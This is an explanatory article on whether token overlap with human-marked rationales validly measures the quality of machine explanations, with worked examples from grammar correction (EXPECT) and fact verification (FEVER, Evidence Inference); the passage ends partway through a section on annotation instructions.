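# Overlap between human and machine rationales as a measure of explanation quality in language tasks

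## What token overlap measures and why its validity is disputed

Language models sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews or hateful and harmless posts, and they also correct texts. The computations behind an output are too complex for a person to follow, so a common way to explain it is to highlight the input words that supposedly led to it, called a rationale. A person can produce a rationale by marking the words that justify a label. A machine rationale can come from the model itself or from a separate explanation method that probes the model from outside. *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, by Sen, Samory and colleagues, gives the example "He's **not too bad**", which an annotator labels positive, with the words in bold as the rationale.

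Researchers often judge a machine rationale by counting how many words it shares with a human rationale for the same text. The human rationale, treated as the correct answer, is called a gold rationale, and the score is called token overlap. A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a model reads text. Once people have marked the texts, the same gold rationales can be used to score any number of explanation methods. High overlap shows that a machine and a person picked the same words. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows that the explanation is good, for whom, and on which tasks.

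### From training aid to gold standard

Human rationales were first used to train models. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used them to help a film-review classifier learn from fewer examples. One of the three researchers highlighted the phrases in 1,800 reviews that indicated whether to see the film or avoid it. For each highlighted phrase, the team made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained the classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the copy. For a positive review x and its copy v, training favoured classifier weights w that satisfied w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is a chosen margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

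The highlights did not need to be complete. The guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything", and of two paid students given the same instructions, one marked about 5 phrases per review and the other about 10. The highlights also left out some useful evidence. A classifier did worse when the team removed the rationales from its training reviews, and worse still when they removed everything except the rationales. Zaidan and colleagues regarded the highlights as noisy, reflecting an annotator's decision "imperfectly and incompletely". In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight.

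Human rationales were only later used as an answer key for scoring machine explanations, and this use met objections early. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) cites a 2016 comparison with human gold explanations and calls such comparisons "somewhat useful". But it argues that people should judge explanations directly, because explanations exist to help users, and that a machine can give a good justification that differs from the human one.

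DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the comparison into a shared benchmark. They converted seven datasets with human rationales to one format, including film reviews, medical trial reports and questions about Wikipedia passages. They also proposed common scores, but did not treat any one of them as the right one. They required a rationale to contain enough evidence to justify the label, but not necessarily all of it. In four of the datasets, the existing rationales were already more or less exhaustive, meaning they marked all the supporting evidence. For the other three, the team collected exhaustive rationales on at least part of the test data.

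Later studies have given annotators looser instructions. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to 2023 in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* and found that researchers often collect human rationales as a gold standard but very rarely instruct annotators to mark all the evidence. Many gold rationales therefore show what annotators considered enough to justify the label, while the machine rationales graded against them may have been selected by a different criterion.

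### How the scores work

Let H be the set of words the person marked and M the set the machine marked. Write |H| for the number of words in H, H ∩ M for the words in both sets, and H ∪ M for the words in at least one of them. Then:

- precision = |H ∩ M| / |M|, the share of the machine's words that are gold;
- recall = |H ∩ M| / |H|, the share of the gold words that the machine found;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall);
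- intersection over union, or IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|.

In the example, the annotator marked "not", "too" and "bad". Suppose one machine marks "not" and "bad", while another marks "too" and "bad". Each marks two of the three gold words and no others. Because the formulas count every word equally, both machines get a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3, an F1 of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.67. But "too bad" leaves out the negation, and on its own it suggests the opposite label. Sen and colleagues use this case to ask whether every word in a human rationale should count the same.

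DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh, because one extra word prevents a match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They instead count a predicted span as a match if its IoU with some gold span is above 0.5, and compute an F1 score from these matches. The result for the example depends on how a span is defined. If all of a machine's words form one span, both machines have an IoU of 0.67 and both match. If each unbroken run of words is a separate span, "too bad" still matches, but "not" and "bad" become two spans with an IoU of 1/3 each, and neither matches. Under this second definition, the rationale that drops the negation gets an F1 of 1 and the better one gets 0. Ferret, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, reports the plain IoU of the whole selection with no threshold, so two studies that both report "IoU" may have computed different things.

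Many explanation methods give each word an importance score instead of selecting words. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues lower a cut-off step by step through the range of scores, treat the words above it as selected, and record precision and recall at each step. They then compute the area under the curve of precision P against recall R, AUPRC = ∫ P(R) dR from R = 0 to R = 1. It reaches 1 when every word in the human rationale ranks above every other word. Human rationales can also give words scores. A hard rationale marks each word as in or out, usually by majority vote among annotators, while a soft rationale gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, so a word chosen by seven in ten annotators scores 0.7.

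Whether precision or recall is more informative depends on how much evidence the annotators marked. If they marked all of it and the machine may pick only three sentences, recall will be low even if the machine picks well, so Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend looking at precision. If the annotators stopped once they had enough evidence, a machine that finds more good evidence will lose precision, and recall is the fairer measure. When neither the human nor the machine rationale is meant to be complete, Herrewijnen and colleagues expect both scores to drop and to be hard to interpret.

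### Agreement by chance

A machine that highlights every word of a text explains nothing, but its recall is 1 and its precision is g, the share of words that are gold. Its F1 is therefore 2g/(1 + g), which is 0.67 if half the words are gold and 0.18 if a tenth are. An F1 of 0.6 would thus be a poor result on the first kind of text and a strong one on the second.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It starts from the observed agreement p_o, the share of words that both sides treat alike, whether by marking them or by leaving them unmarked. From this it subtracts p_e, the agreement to expect if each side marked words at its own usual rate but at random:

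κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If the two sides mark shares a and b of the words, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, also works with more than two annotators. The table gives the scores for the example, counting "He's" as one word and pooling all of a machine's marks.

| Machine marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Kappa |
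|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "too", "bad" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| all four words | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Highlighting the whole sentence scores higher than both real attempts on F1 and IoU, and only kappa reveals the problem. But kappa still gives the same score to the rationale without the negation and the one with it, because chance correction adjusts for how many words the human and the machine each mark, not for which words carry the meaning.

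The effect is large in published results. As a baseline, DeYoung and colleagues also scored words at random. On CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions in which people marked much of the text, random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.594. Attention weights, the weights a network learns to place on the words it reads, reached 0.606. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text, reached 0.544, below random. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about long Wikipedia passages, random scores reached 0.074 and attention 0.525. Someone comparing only the attention figures would conclude that attention matches people better on CoS-E. Rescaling both figures against their random baselines, as kappa does, gives about 0.03 for CoS-E and 0.49 for BoolQ. Any claim that overlap works better on one task than on another therefore has to account for the random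 baselines first.

How much people agree with one another also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that annotators who agree on a label often differ on the rationale, and that agreement on rationales is often low, though usually above random. When two people rarely mark the same words, a machine has little chance of matching either of them. Agreement is relatively high in the ERASER datasets, with mean kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 wherever the team measured it.

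### Plausibility, faithfulness and validity

Even after correction for chance, it is unclear what an overlap score is evidence of. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If it is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

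Researchers usually classify token overlap as a measure of plausibility. Ferret labels token F1, IoU and AUPRC as plausibility scores in its code, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found the word used for persuasiveness, usefulness and similarity to human explanations. An explanation can be similar to a human one without being persuasive. "Too bad" has an F1 of 0.8, but it would persuade hardly anyone that the sentence is praise. Overlap can also be close to zero when the reasons are nearly identical. Herrewijnen and colleagues imagine a person who marks "a well-written novel" to show that a review concerns a book, and a model that highlights "an engaging book". Overlap is at best a stand-in for plausibility, which could be measured directly by asking people whether the explanation convinces them.

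The case for token overlap as a measure of faithfulness is much weaker. When DeYoung and colleagues introduced their scores, they noted that agreement with human rationales does not establish whether the model relied on those words. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that faithfulness tests should not use human gold labels at all. In their view, an explanation method should work as well on a model's mistakes as on its correct answers, and comparing its output with human reasons brings in a view of what the model should have done. They also object to having people judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

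ERASER therefore has separate tests for faithfulness. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on text x, and r is the rationale, then:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), which should be high;
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone), which should be low.

DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness measure tests whether a model depends on a machine rationale by deleting the rationale and comparing the model's results with and without it. Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 training method used the same technique, but deleted human rationales to make the model depend on them.

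An example with invented numbers shows what the tests add. Suppose a classifier gives "He's not too bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive, "He's" alone 0.50, and "not too bad" alone 0.88. The rationale "not too bad" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.02, both good. If the rationale is only "too bad" and the classifier responds to negation, the probability might fall to 0.10, for a sufficiency of 0.80. The test would then reveal an omission that F1 could not. But if the probability stays at 0.88 because the classifier has learned an odd association with the word "too", then "too bad" may well be the faithful rationale, and adding "not" to please a human reader would hide the fault.

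Overlap keeps some of its appeal because faithfulness is hard to test. These tests work by erasing words, which, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They do not necessarily endorse that assumption, and negation is an obvious counterexample. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may have little to do with the original text. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and call for measuring faithfulness by degree. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. In *Evaluating and Characterizing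 Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan found that human rationales do not necessarily score well on automated tests of this kind.

One reason Herrewijnen and colleagues give for comparing human and machine rationales is that a mismatch may reveal that the model has learned a shortcut. For example, a model's rationales for classifying posts as hateful may repeatedly highlight usernames or punctuation. This inference depends on the quality of the explanation method. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a person looking at a strange explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A reassuring explanation is also ambiguous, since a faulty method can make a faulty model look sensible.

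An overlap score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, for a stated use. An F1 of 0.8 might support the claim that a method picks the words people pick. People might also use it to claim that users will find the explanation convincing, that the model relied on those words, or that a user should accept the model's output. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since a score can be valid for one claim but not for another.

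### The claim about spellcheckers and moderators

Sen and colleagues argue that the validity of token overlap depends on the task. They argue that overlap between human and machine rationales can help people decide whether to accept a spellchecker's suggestions, but gives moderators little information about subjective or ambiguous concepts like sexism or hate speech. The volume for the EACL workshop *Bridging Human–Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists their paper as non-archival, meaning that it was scheduled for presentation but left out of the proceedings.

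Sen and colleagues say that annotators judge sexism from their own experience, so disagreement among them is not simply noise to average away, and the examples they disagree on may be the ones that show what the concept covers. Dataset builders often discard those examples. Using human rationales as the gold standard also assumes that people can mark all the relevant patterns and nothing else, which fails when a system is meant to find patterns nobody has noticed. Studies of overlap also tend to leave out texts the model got wrong, where a user would most want to know how good the explanation is.

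The paper offers no argument about spelling. The most likely argument is that a dictionary settles the right correction, and that anyone asked for the reason would point to the same misspelt word. Even if so, overlap does not directly show whether to accept a correction. That depends on whether the output is right, and an explanation can be excellent while the output is wrong. A person typing a new sentence also has no gold rationale to compare with the highlight. Overlap could help only indirectly, if results on test sentences showed that corrections with well-placed highlights are more often right, or if users checked for themselves whether the highlight falls on the error.

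Sen and colleagues later qualify their claim about content moderators, too. They divide users into decision makers, who act on a system's output, and sense makers, such as social scientists looking for unexpected patterns in texts. They count moderators as decision makers and say that such users can compare machine rationales with human ones, provided the metric accounts for the weight of different words. Their objection would then be partly to crude metrics and only partly to contested concepts. A better formula could fix the metrics, but the concepts would remain as disputed as before. The paper does not settle how much of the objection concerns each. Sen and colleagues suggest that explanations of a classifier of moral values might overlap less with human rationales than those of a sentiment classifier, which explains why a score could be low but does not show that the score is uninformative.

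Sen and colleagues did not test their claim experimentally, but it can be tested. If it is right, people who agree on a spellchecker's correction should also agree on what to highlight, and high overlap should go along with correct output. In content moderation, people who agree that a post is sexist should often mark different words in it, and moderators should make no better decisions with high-overlap explanations than with low-overlap ones.

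## Spelling and grammar correction

Corrections should be the easiest case for token overlap. The location of the evidence for a correction partly determines whether highlighted words can help a user decide to accept it.

### Three worked errors

In "You will recieve it tomorrow", the error is a non-word, a string that no dictionary lists. A person asked to mark the reason for the correction will mark "recieve", and a spellchecker will highlight the same word because that is the word it replaces, so F1 and kappa are both 1. Chance does not explain this agreement, since highlighting all five words would give an F1 of 0.33 and a kappa of 0. The score is high because there is nothing else to mark. It therefore does not measure whether the correction is right, and a checker that changed "recieve" to "relieve" would also get a perfect score.

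Some non-words need context to be corrected. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) gives the example "actuall", which could be "actual" with a repeated letter or "actually" with a missing one. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 17th Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop* (2018), two annotators separately corrected 55 non-word errors and agreed on 89% of them. The researchers dropped eight errors, including "gon", as ambiguous. For such errors, the misspelt word alone does not explain why one correction is better than another.

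In "Their is a parcel at the door", "their" is a real word used wrongly, so the evidence of the error is in the words around it. One person might mark only "is", another "is a parcel", and another "Their is". All three would change "their" to "there", yet the F1 between any two of these rationales is only 0.40 to 0.67. Instructions on whether to mark the error itself, for example, could reduce this disagreement, but the score would then partly measure who had followed the instructions.

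Zesch, Gardner and Bexte (2025), in *Transformer-Based Real-Word Spelling Error Feedback with Configurable Confusion Sets*, built a checker for real-word spelling errors that uses lists of words writers often confuse, such as "their", "there" and "they". The checker hides the writer's word, uses a language model to estimate how likely each word on the list is in the gap, and flags an error if an alternative is at least ten times as likely as the original. In "People with lots of honey usually live in big houses", "money" gets a probability of 0.522 and "honey" 0.00004. These probabilities depend on the whole sentence, so identifying which context words mattered would require a separate explanation method.

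In "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the verb is wrong because it must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, used agreement errors like this to test methods that explain why a model prefers one word to another. Their sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A program parsed each sentence and marked the subject as the evidence, so the gold rationale came from a grammar rule. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) scores explanation methods on such sentences by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the evidence word. A method that ranks "cabinet" first and "keys" second gets 0.5. *NormXLogit* (2024) uses the same kind of rule-based evidence as the ground truth, for example "sister"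 in "The sister of doctors writes".

Token overlap works better for agreement errors than for the other two cases, because the rationale is short, easy to defend and not simply the error itself. But it is no better as a test of faithfulness. Suppose the human rationale is "keys", but a model prefers "is" because "cabinet" is singular. A faithful explanation would highlight "cabinet" and get an F1 of 0, while one that highlighted "keys" would get 1 despite missing the cause of the mistake.

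### Evidence words for grammatical corrections

Fei and colleagues (*Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations*, 2023) introduced EXPECT, a dataset of about 20,000 English sentences with human rationales for their corrections. Annotators marked evidence words, the words that give the reason for a correction, and assigned each error to one of 15 types. If a sentence had several errors, the team made one copy for each, so every copy had a single error to explain. Test sentences average 29 words, and about 60% of them have evidence words.

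Fei and colleagues report a human F1 of 76.73 out of 100 for the evidence words, but no kappa. Their scoring counted an evidence word as found only if the error type was also right, so some of the shortfall may come from disagreement about types. People may agree more on corrections than on the reasons for them. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), raters judged language-model feedback on twenty sentences with typical learner errors and agreed on more than 90% of their judgements before any discussion. The two figures come from different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

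Fei and colleagues also compared token F1 with people's judgements and found a correlation of only 0.46. F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, correlated best. They then had five learners rate how helpful the explanations were, and concluded that explanations can help learners understand a grammar rule and decide whether to accept a correction. That conclusion is close to the claim about spellcheckers, but it is based on only five learners' ratings of helpfulness, which don't show whether explanations lead learners to accept the right corrections.

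In *Corrections Meet Explanations*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared EXPECT with its source and found that over 54% of the development and test sentences contained errors that the dataset had left uncorrected. For example, in "However I sometimes do skipping to fit myself", EXPECT corrects "fit myself" but not the missing comma after "However". A model that found and explained the comma error would lose points for a sound explanation. Ye and colleagues corrected the extra errors automatically and kept the original evidence words.

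They then trained three language models, BART, T5 and Llama 3, to correct a sentence and pick out the evidence words. Some versions produced the evidence first and others the correction first. The table gives their test scores out of 100.

| Model | Produced first | Evidence F1 | Correction F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | evidence | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| BART | correction | 46.6 | 37.2 |
| T5 | evidence | 33.4 | 37.2 |
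| T5 | correction | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 | evidence | 17.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3 | correction | 38.4 | 35.0 |

When Llama 3 produced the correction before the evidence, its overlap with the human evidence more than doubled, but its corrections became slightly worse. BART shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, and only T5 improved on both. Higher overlap therefore does not reliably show which system corrects better. The order also matters for faithfulness. Ye and colleagues suggest that evidence is easier to find once a specific correction is available. If so, the highest overlap came from explaining a correction the model had already written.

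The human evidence words carry information about the correction. When Ye and colleagues gave BART the human evidence along with the sentence, its correction F0.5 rose from 36.2 to 45.6. Random words from the sentence did not help. Random words within five places of the correction raised the score to 40.3, so a good part of the benefit came from indicating roughly where the correction was.

Position can also inflate overlap, because over 90% of the evidence words in EXPECT lie within five words of the correction. In a sentence with three evidence words and a one-word correction in the middle, a system that marked all ten neighbouring words would find about 2.7 of the three on average. It would have a precision of 0.27, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.42 without using any grammar. Its score would be lower over the whole test set, where about 40% of sentences have no evidence words. Those sentences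 also distort exact-match scores. Ye and colleagues found that a system that marks nothing beats most trained systems on exact match, although its F1 is zero.

Fei and colleagues deliberately gave spelling errors no evidence words, and no published study appears to have measured overlap with human rationales for spelling correction alone. Work on interpretable spelling correction has used other tests. *TiSpell* (2025), on Tibetan, plots the attention weights for one sentence with a missing syllable, where the model attends most to the gap. An omission of this kind leaves no wrong word for a person to mark. Wang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *AxBERT*, built a Chinese spelling corrector, aligned its attention with statistics on which characters tend to occur together, and measured interpretability partly by how similar the two were. They also altered the statistics for character pairs that the system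 had corrected, and with a large enough change, it left about 78% of those pairs uncorrected. This second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than overlap would, because it changes something the system is supposed to rely on and observes the effect.

### Written explanations from language models

Much of the recent work has moved from highlighted words to explanations in sentences or categories. *EXCGEC* (2024), a Chinese benchmark, criticises EXPECT for lacking natural-language explanations and supplies them for 8,216 samples. Maity and Deroy (2025), in *Leveraging Prompt-Tuning for Bengali Grammatical Error Explanation Using Large Language Models*, had Bengali instructors check explanations from GPT-4 and two other models for wrong error types and wrong reasons. *ArabiGEE* (2026) explains each Arabic correction with one or more types from a fixed taxonomy, because a single word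 can be wrong in several ways. *RE²* (2025) retrieves examples with similar explanations to help a model correct Chinese sentences. None of these approaches requires a model's highlights to match a human's.

*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026), from a language-tutoring company, describes a system that finds each use of a grammar concept in a learner's sentence, marks the exact span, judges the use correct or incorrect, and explains the incorrect ones. On 2,977 test utterances, most of them containing errors, a small fine-tuned model matched the human annotation on both concept and span with 87.0% precision and 85.3% recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working from a prompt, reached 73.2% and 64.0%. But after a human audit of the written explanations, about 95% were acceptable for each model, with no significant difference.

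The spans in this system mark where a concept occurs, which is not necessarily the reason for a correction, and the span scores include correct uses that have no explanation. Even so, the two models differed greatly in how well they matched human spans but showed no visible difference in the quality of their explanations. GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, had initially judged 99.1% of GPT-5.4's explanations acceptable, compared with 93.9% of the small model's, but this difference disappeared once people checked the judgements.

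### Certifying a system and vetting a correction

When a test set has reference corrections, researchers can measure a system's accuracy directly. Overlap with human rationales cannot improve on that measurement, but it can show whether the system also points to the reason a teacher would give, which may matter as much to a learner as the correction. A high overlap score on a suitable test set could help certify a system for teaching.

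A user checking one correction in a new sentence has no gold rationale to compare with the model's, and the average overlap score from a test set doesn't help them tell whether that correction is good.

An example with invented numbers shows how average overlap can mislead here. Two systems each make 1,000 corrections, of which 900 are right. In both, the highlight matches the human rationale for 810 of the right corrections. It also matches for 80 of the wrong ones in system A, but for only 20 in system B. System A therefore has the higher overlap, with 890 matches against 830. But a correction with a matching highlight is right 91% of the time in system A and 98% of the time in system B, so system B's highlights are more useful for vetting.

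Ye and colleagues' main results give separate averages for evidence and corrections, so they cannot show which pattern their models follow. Celikik and colleagues' figures give part of the answer. When the small model matched the human annotation on concept and span, it still misjudged whether the learner's usage was correct about 5% of the time, compared with about 8% for GPT-5.4. An exact match on the span therefore does not guarantee a correct verdict. Determining whether a match makes a correct verdict more likely would also require the error rate for spans that did not match.

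A user who knows the agreement rule and sees "keys" highlighted can confirm the change from "is" to "are". A learner who does not know the rule has less basis for judging the change, and Ye and colleagues warn that convincing but wrong explanations can create unwarranted confidence. A measure of the system's certainty can be more practical for vetting corrections because it needs no human rationale. When Zesch and colleagues required the alternative word to be 100 times as likely as the original, instead of ten times, false alarms on their balanced set of news sentences almost disappeared, and the checker missed about 8% of the errors.

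### Where corrections stop being verifiable

Some errors have more than one valid correction, and the rationale can change with the choice. In "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the evidence word is "keys" if "is" is changed to "are". If the writer meant a single key, "keys" would be changed to "key" and the evidence word would be "is". The two rationales have zero overlap, although both corrections are grammatical. Sometimes the original needs no correction. Zesch and colleagues examined 13 false alarms in news text and attributed six to contexts where both the original word and the alternative were possible. For example, "there" could replace "they" in "But they are two distinct and separate occurrences".

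Checking a correction is harder still when a system rewrites for style. Shortening "in order to" to "to" may improve a sentence, but no word in the longer phrase can be marked as evidence of an error. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) scores language models' corrections on five measures, which cover fluency, preserved meaning and reliability. A system can therefore turn a learner's sentence into good English and still fail by changing what the learner meant. The paper reports significant limitations in the two measures that work without a reference correction.

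The rules also change over time. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tells contributors to verify that a supposed mistake still counts as one, since language authorities sometimes accept forms they once rejected. It also warns that language models asked for examples of errors often suggest acceptable sentences. Rules differ between dialects too. "We was" is regular in several dialects of English. A checker that changed it to "we were" and highlighted "we" would match a rationale based on standard English perfectly, but a novelist writing dialogue in one of those dialects would be right to reject the correction.

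## Finding evidence for a claim in a document

In fact verification, a system judges a claim against a document, and the rationale is the passage that proves the answer. A reader can use it to check the verdict, whereas a highlighted word can show where a spelling mistake is without showing that the correction is right. People can usually tell whether a passage proves a claim, which should favour scoring rationales by overlap. The main problem is that the gold rationale may be incomplete, because documents often contain several proofs of the same claim and the annotator may have marked only one.

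### Wikipedia claims and clinical trials

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. Some verdicts need more than one sentence. For example, to confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a reader needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

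*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Evidence Inference dataset. A model takes a full trial report, about 4,200 words on average, and predicts whether, compared with an alternative, a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Doctors wrote the questions, answered them and marked the supporting passages. The right passage depends on the question. In one trial, the drug infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but patients on it took significantly more painkillers, so a passage that supports the answer about pain doesn't support the answer about painkiller use.

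Even in these tasks, people have to agree on what counts as proof. Thorne and colleagues preferred the label "not enough information" when a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer seemed to refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold both citizenships. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 FEVER claims, their kappa was 0.68, which means they sometimes disagreed on the verdict.

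### How well people agree on the evidence

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement on rationales for six of the seven datasets in ERASER.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Kappa | Annotators per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 0.85 | 2 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.74 | 3 | 9,807 |
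| MultiRC | whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 0.73 | 2 | 99 |
| Film reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 0.71 | 2 | 96 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question | 0.62 | 3 | 199 |
| CoS-E | the answer to a commonsense question | 0.62 | 2 | 100 |
| Evidence Inference | what effect a treatment had | not measured | – | – |

The highest agreement figure comes from the smallest sample, 24 documents. If the spread of 0.196 that DeYoung and colleagues report for FEVER is a standard deviation across documents, the mean has a standard error of about 0.04, and the true average could plausibly lie between 0.77 and 0.93. A bigger concern is that members of the team marked the documents themselves and compared the result with the existing rationales, so people less familiar with the task might agree less. The team had also removed claims that lacked enough information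 and those with evidence in more than one document. Because FEVER annotators mark whole sentences, they also cannot disagree about where a phrase begins or ends.

For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, the team compared each annotator with the majority vote. This raises agreement because the vote includes that annotator's own marks. In the film reviews, annotators had on average marked 99% of the words in the majority rationale, but only 69% of the words they marked were in it. This would be expected if a word counted only when both annotators marked it.

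None of the seven datasets concerns a contested social concept such as sexism or hate speech, so the table cannot show whether agreement falls when people dispute the concept. Agreement also does not simply rise with how factual the task is, since BoolQ's questions have factual answers but its kappa is lower than that of the film reviews.

### Two proofs of one claim

In an invented example, the claim is "Lake Orrin is in Scotland" and the document has ten sentences. Sentence A says that the lake lies in the Scottish Highlands, and sentence B says that it is the fourth-largest lake in Scotland. Either one proves the claim. The annotator marks A and stops, as the instructions allow, and the machine picks B. Precision, recall, F1 and IoU are all 0, although the machine's explanation is correct. Correcting for chance makes the result look even worse. The annotator and the machine agree on eight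 of the ten sentences, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

The scores change with what each side set out to mark. Sentence C in the table is irrelevant to the claim.

| Human marked | Machine picked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 0 | 0 |
| A | A and B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A and B | 1 | 1 |

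Under Herrewijnen and colleagues' rule, recall is the fairer score in the third row, where only the annotator stopped at one proof. Precision is fairer in the fourth row, where only the machine stopped at one proof. If both stop at one proof, neither score can distinguish the valid sentence B from the irrelevant sentence C.

Even when a rationale is exhaustive, a plain list of marked sentences doesn't show whether the reader needs all of them or just one. The claim about the Rodney King riots needs two sentences, so a system that finds only one of them has not proved it. If the annotator marked A and B but B is enough alone, a system that finds only B has proved its claim. Both systems get a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Thorne and colleagues deal with this by recording alternative sets of evidence and accepting any one complete set, which works only if the annotators found the alternatives.

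The annotators often missed usable evidence. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators recheck 1% of the data with no suggested time limit, searching all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Measured against the experts' evidence, the ordinary annotations had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 72%. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. A system that cited one of those sentences would have given good evidence but received no credit for it. Thorne and colleagues acknowledged that complete annotation was not feasible and recommended having people check the sentences that the scoring had counted as wrong.

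Trial reports have the same problem, since an abstract often repeats a result from the body. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) added 2,503 questions to the dataset. Of these, 48.4% were answerable from the abstract alone, yet 63.0% of the marked passages were outside the abstract. If each question has about the same number of marked passages, at least 11% of the passages were outside the abstract but belonged to questions answerable from it.

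Their system picks one sentence from the report, then answers from that sentence and the question. Where the correct answer was "no significant difference", it picked the evidence the doctors had marked 67% of the time but answered correctly 84% of the time. In at least 17% of these cases, it therefore gave a correct answer with a sentence the doctors had not marked. Some of those sentences may also support the answer, while in other cases the system may have guessed from the question, but the overlap score is the same for both.

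For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals to mark all the evidence in some trial reports, which took 31 minutes and cost $13 per report. They marked 4.47% of the text, compared with 1.38% in the original validation data. For film reviews, the share was 19.10% with exhaustive marking, compared with 7.45% in the original data. If the shares for trial reports applied to the same texts, and the fuller rationales contained the original ones, a system that found all the evidence and nothing else would have a precision of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.47 against the original rationales.

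More complete training data can lower a system's score. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, used three language models to look for evidence that FEVER's annotators had missed, and added the sentences that most of the models chose. Training on the fuller evidence raised a model's recall on FEVER from 83.3% to 85.9%, but lowered its precision from 77.9% to 71.6% and also lowered its F1. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence marked by domain experts, the same change raised F1 from 52.7 to 70.8 out of 100. Some of the sentences counted as wrong on FEVER may therefore be valid evidence that the annotators missed.

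### How instructions and interfaces change the rationale

Asking annotators to mark everything may not be enough to get an exhaustive rationale. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 people label the same ten film reviews and asked nearly all of them to mark their reasons. Each participant in the first group received one of six versions of the instructions. One version asked for the "most important" words and phrases, and another for "ALL" those that suggested the label. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the version, but the differences between versions were not significant. Individuals varied more. Under one version, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

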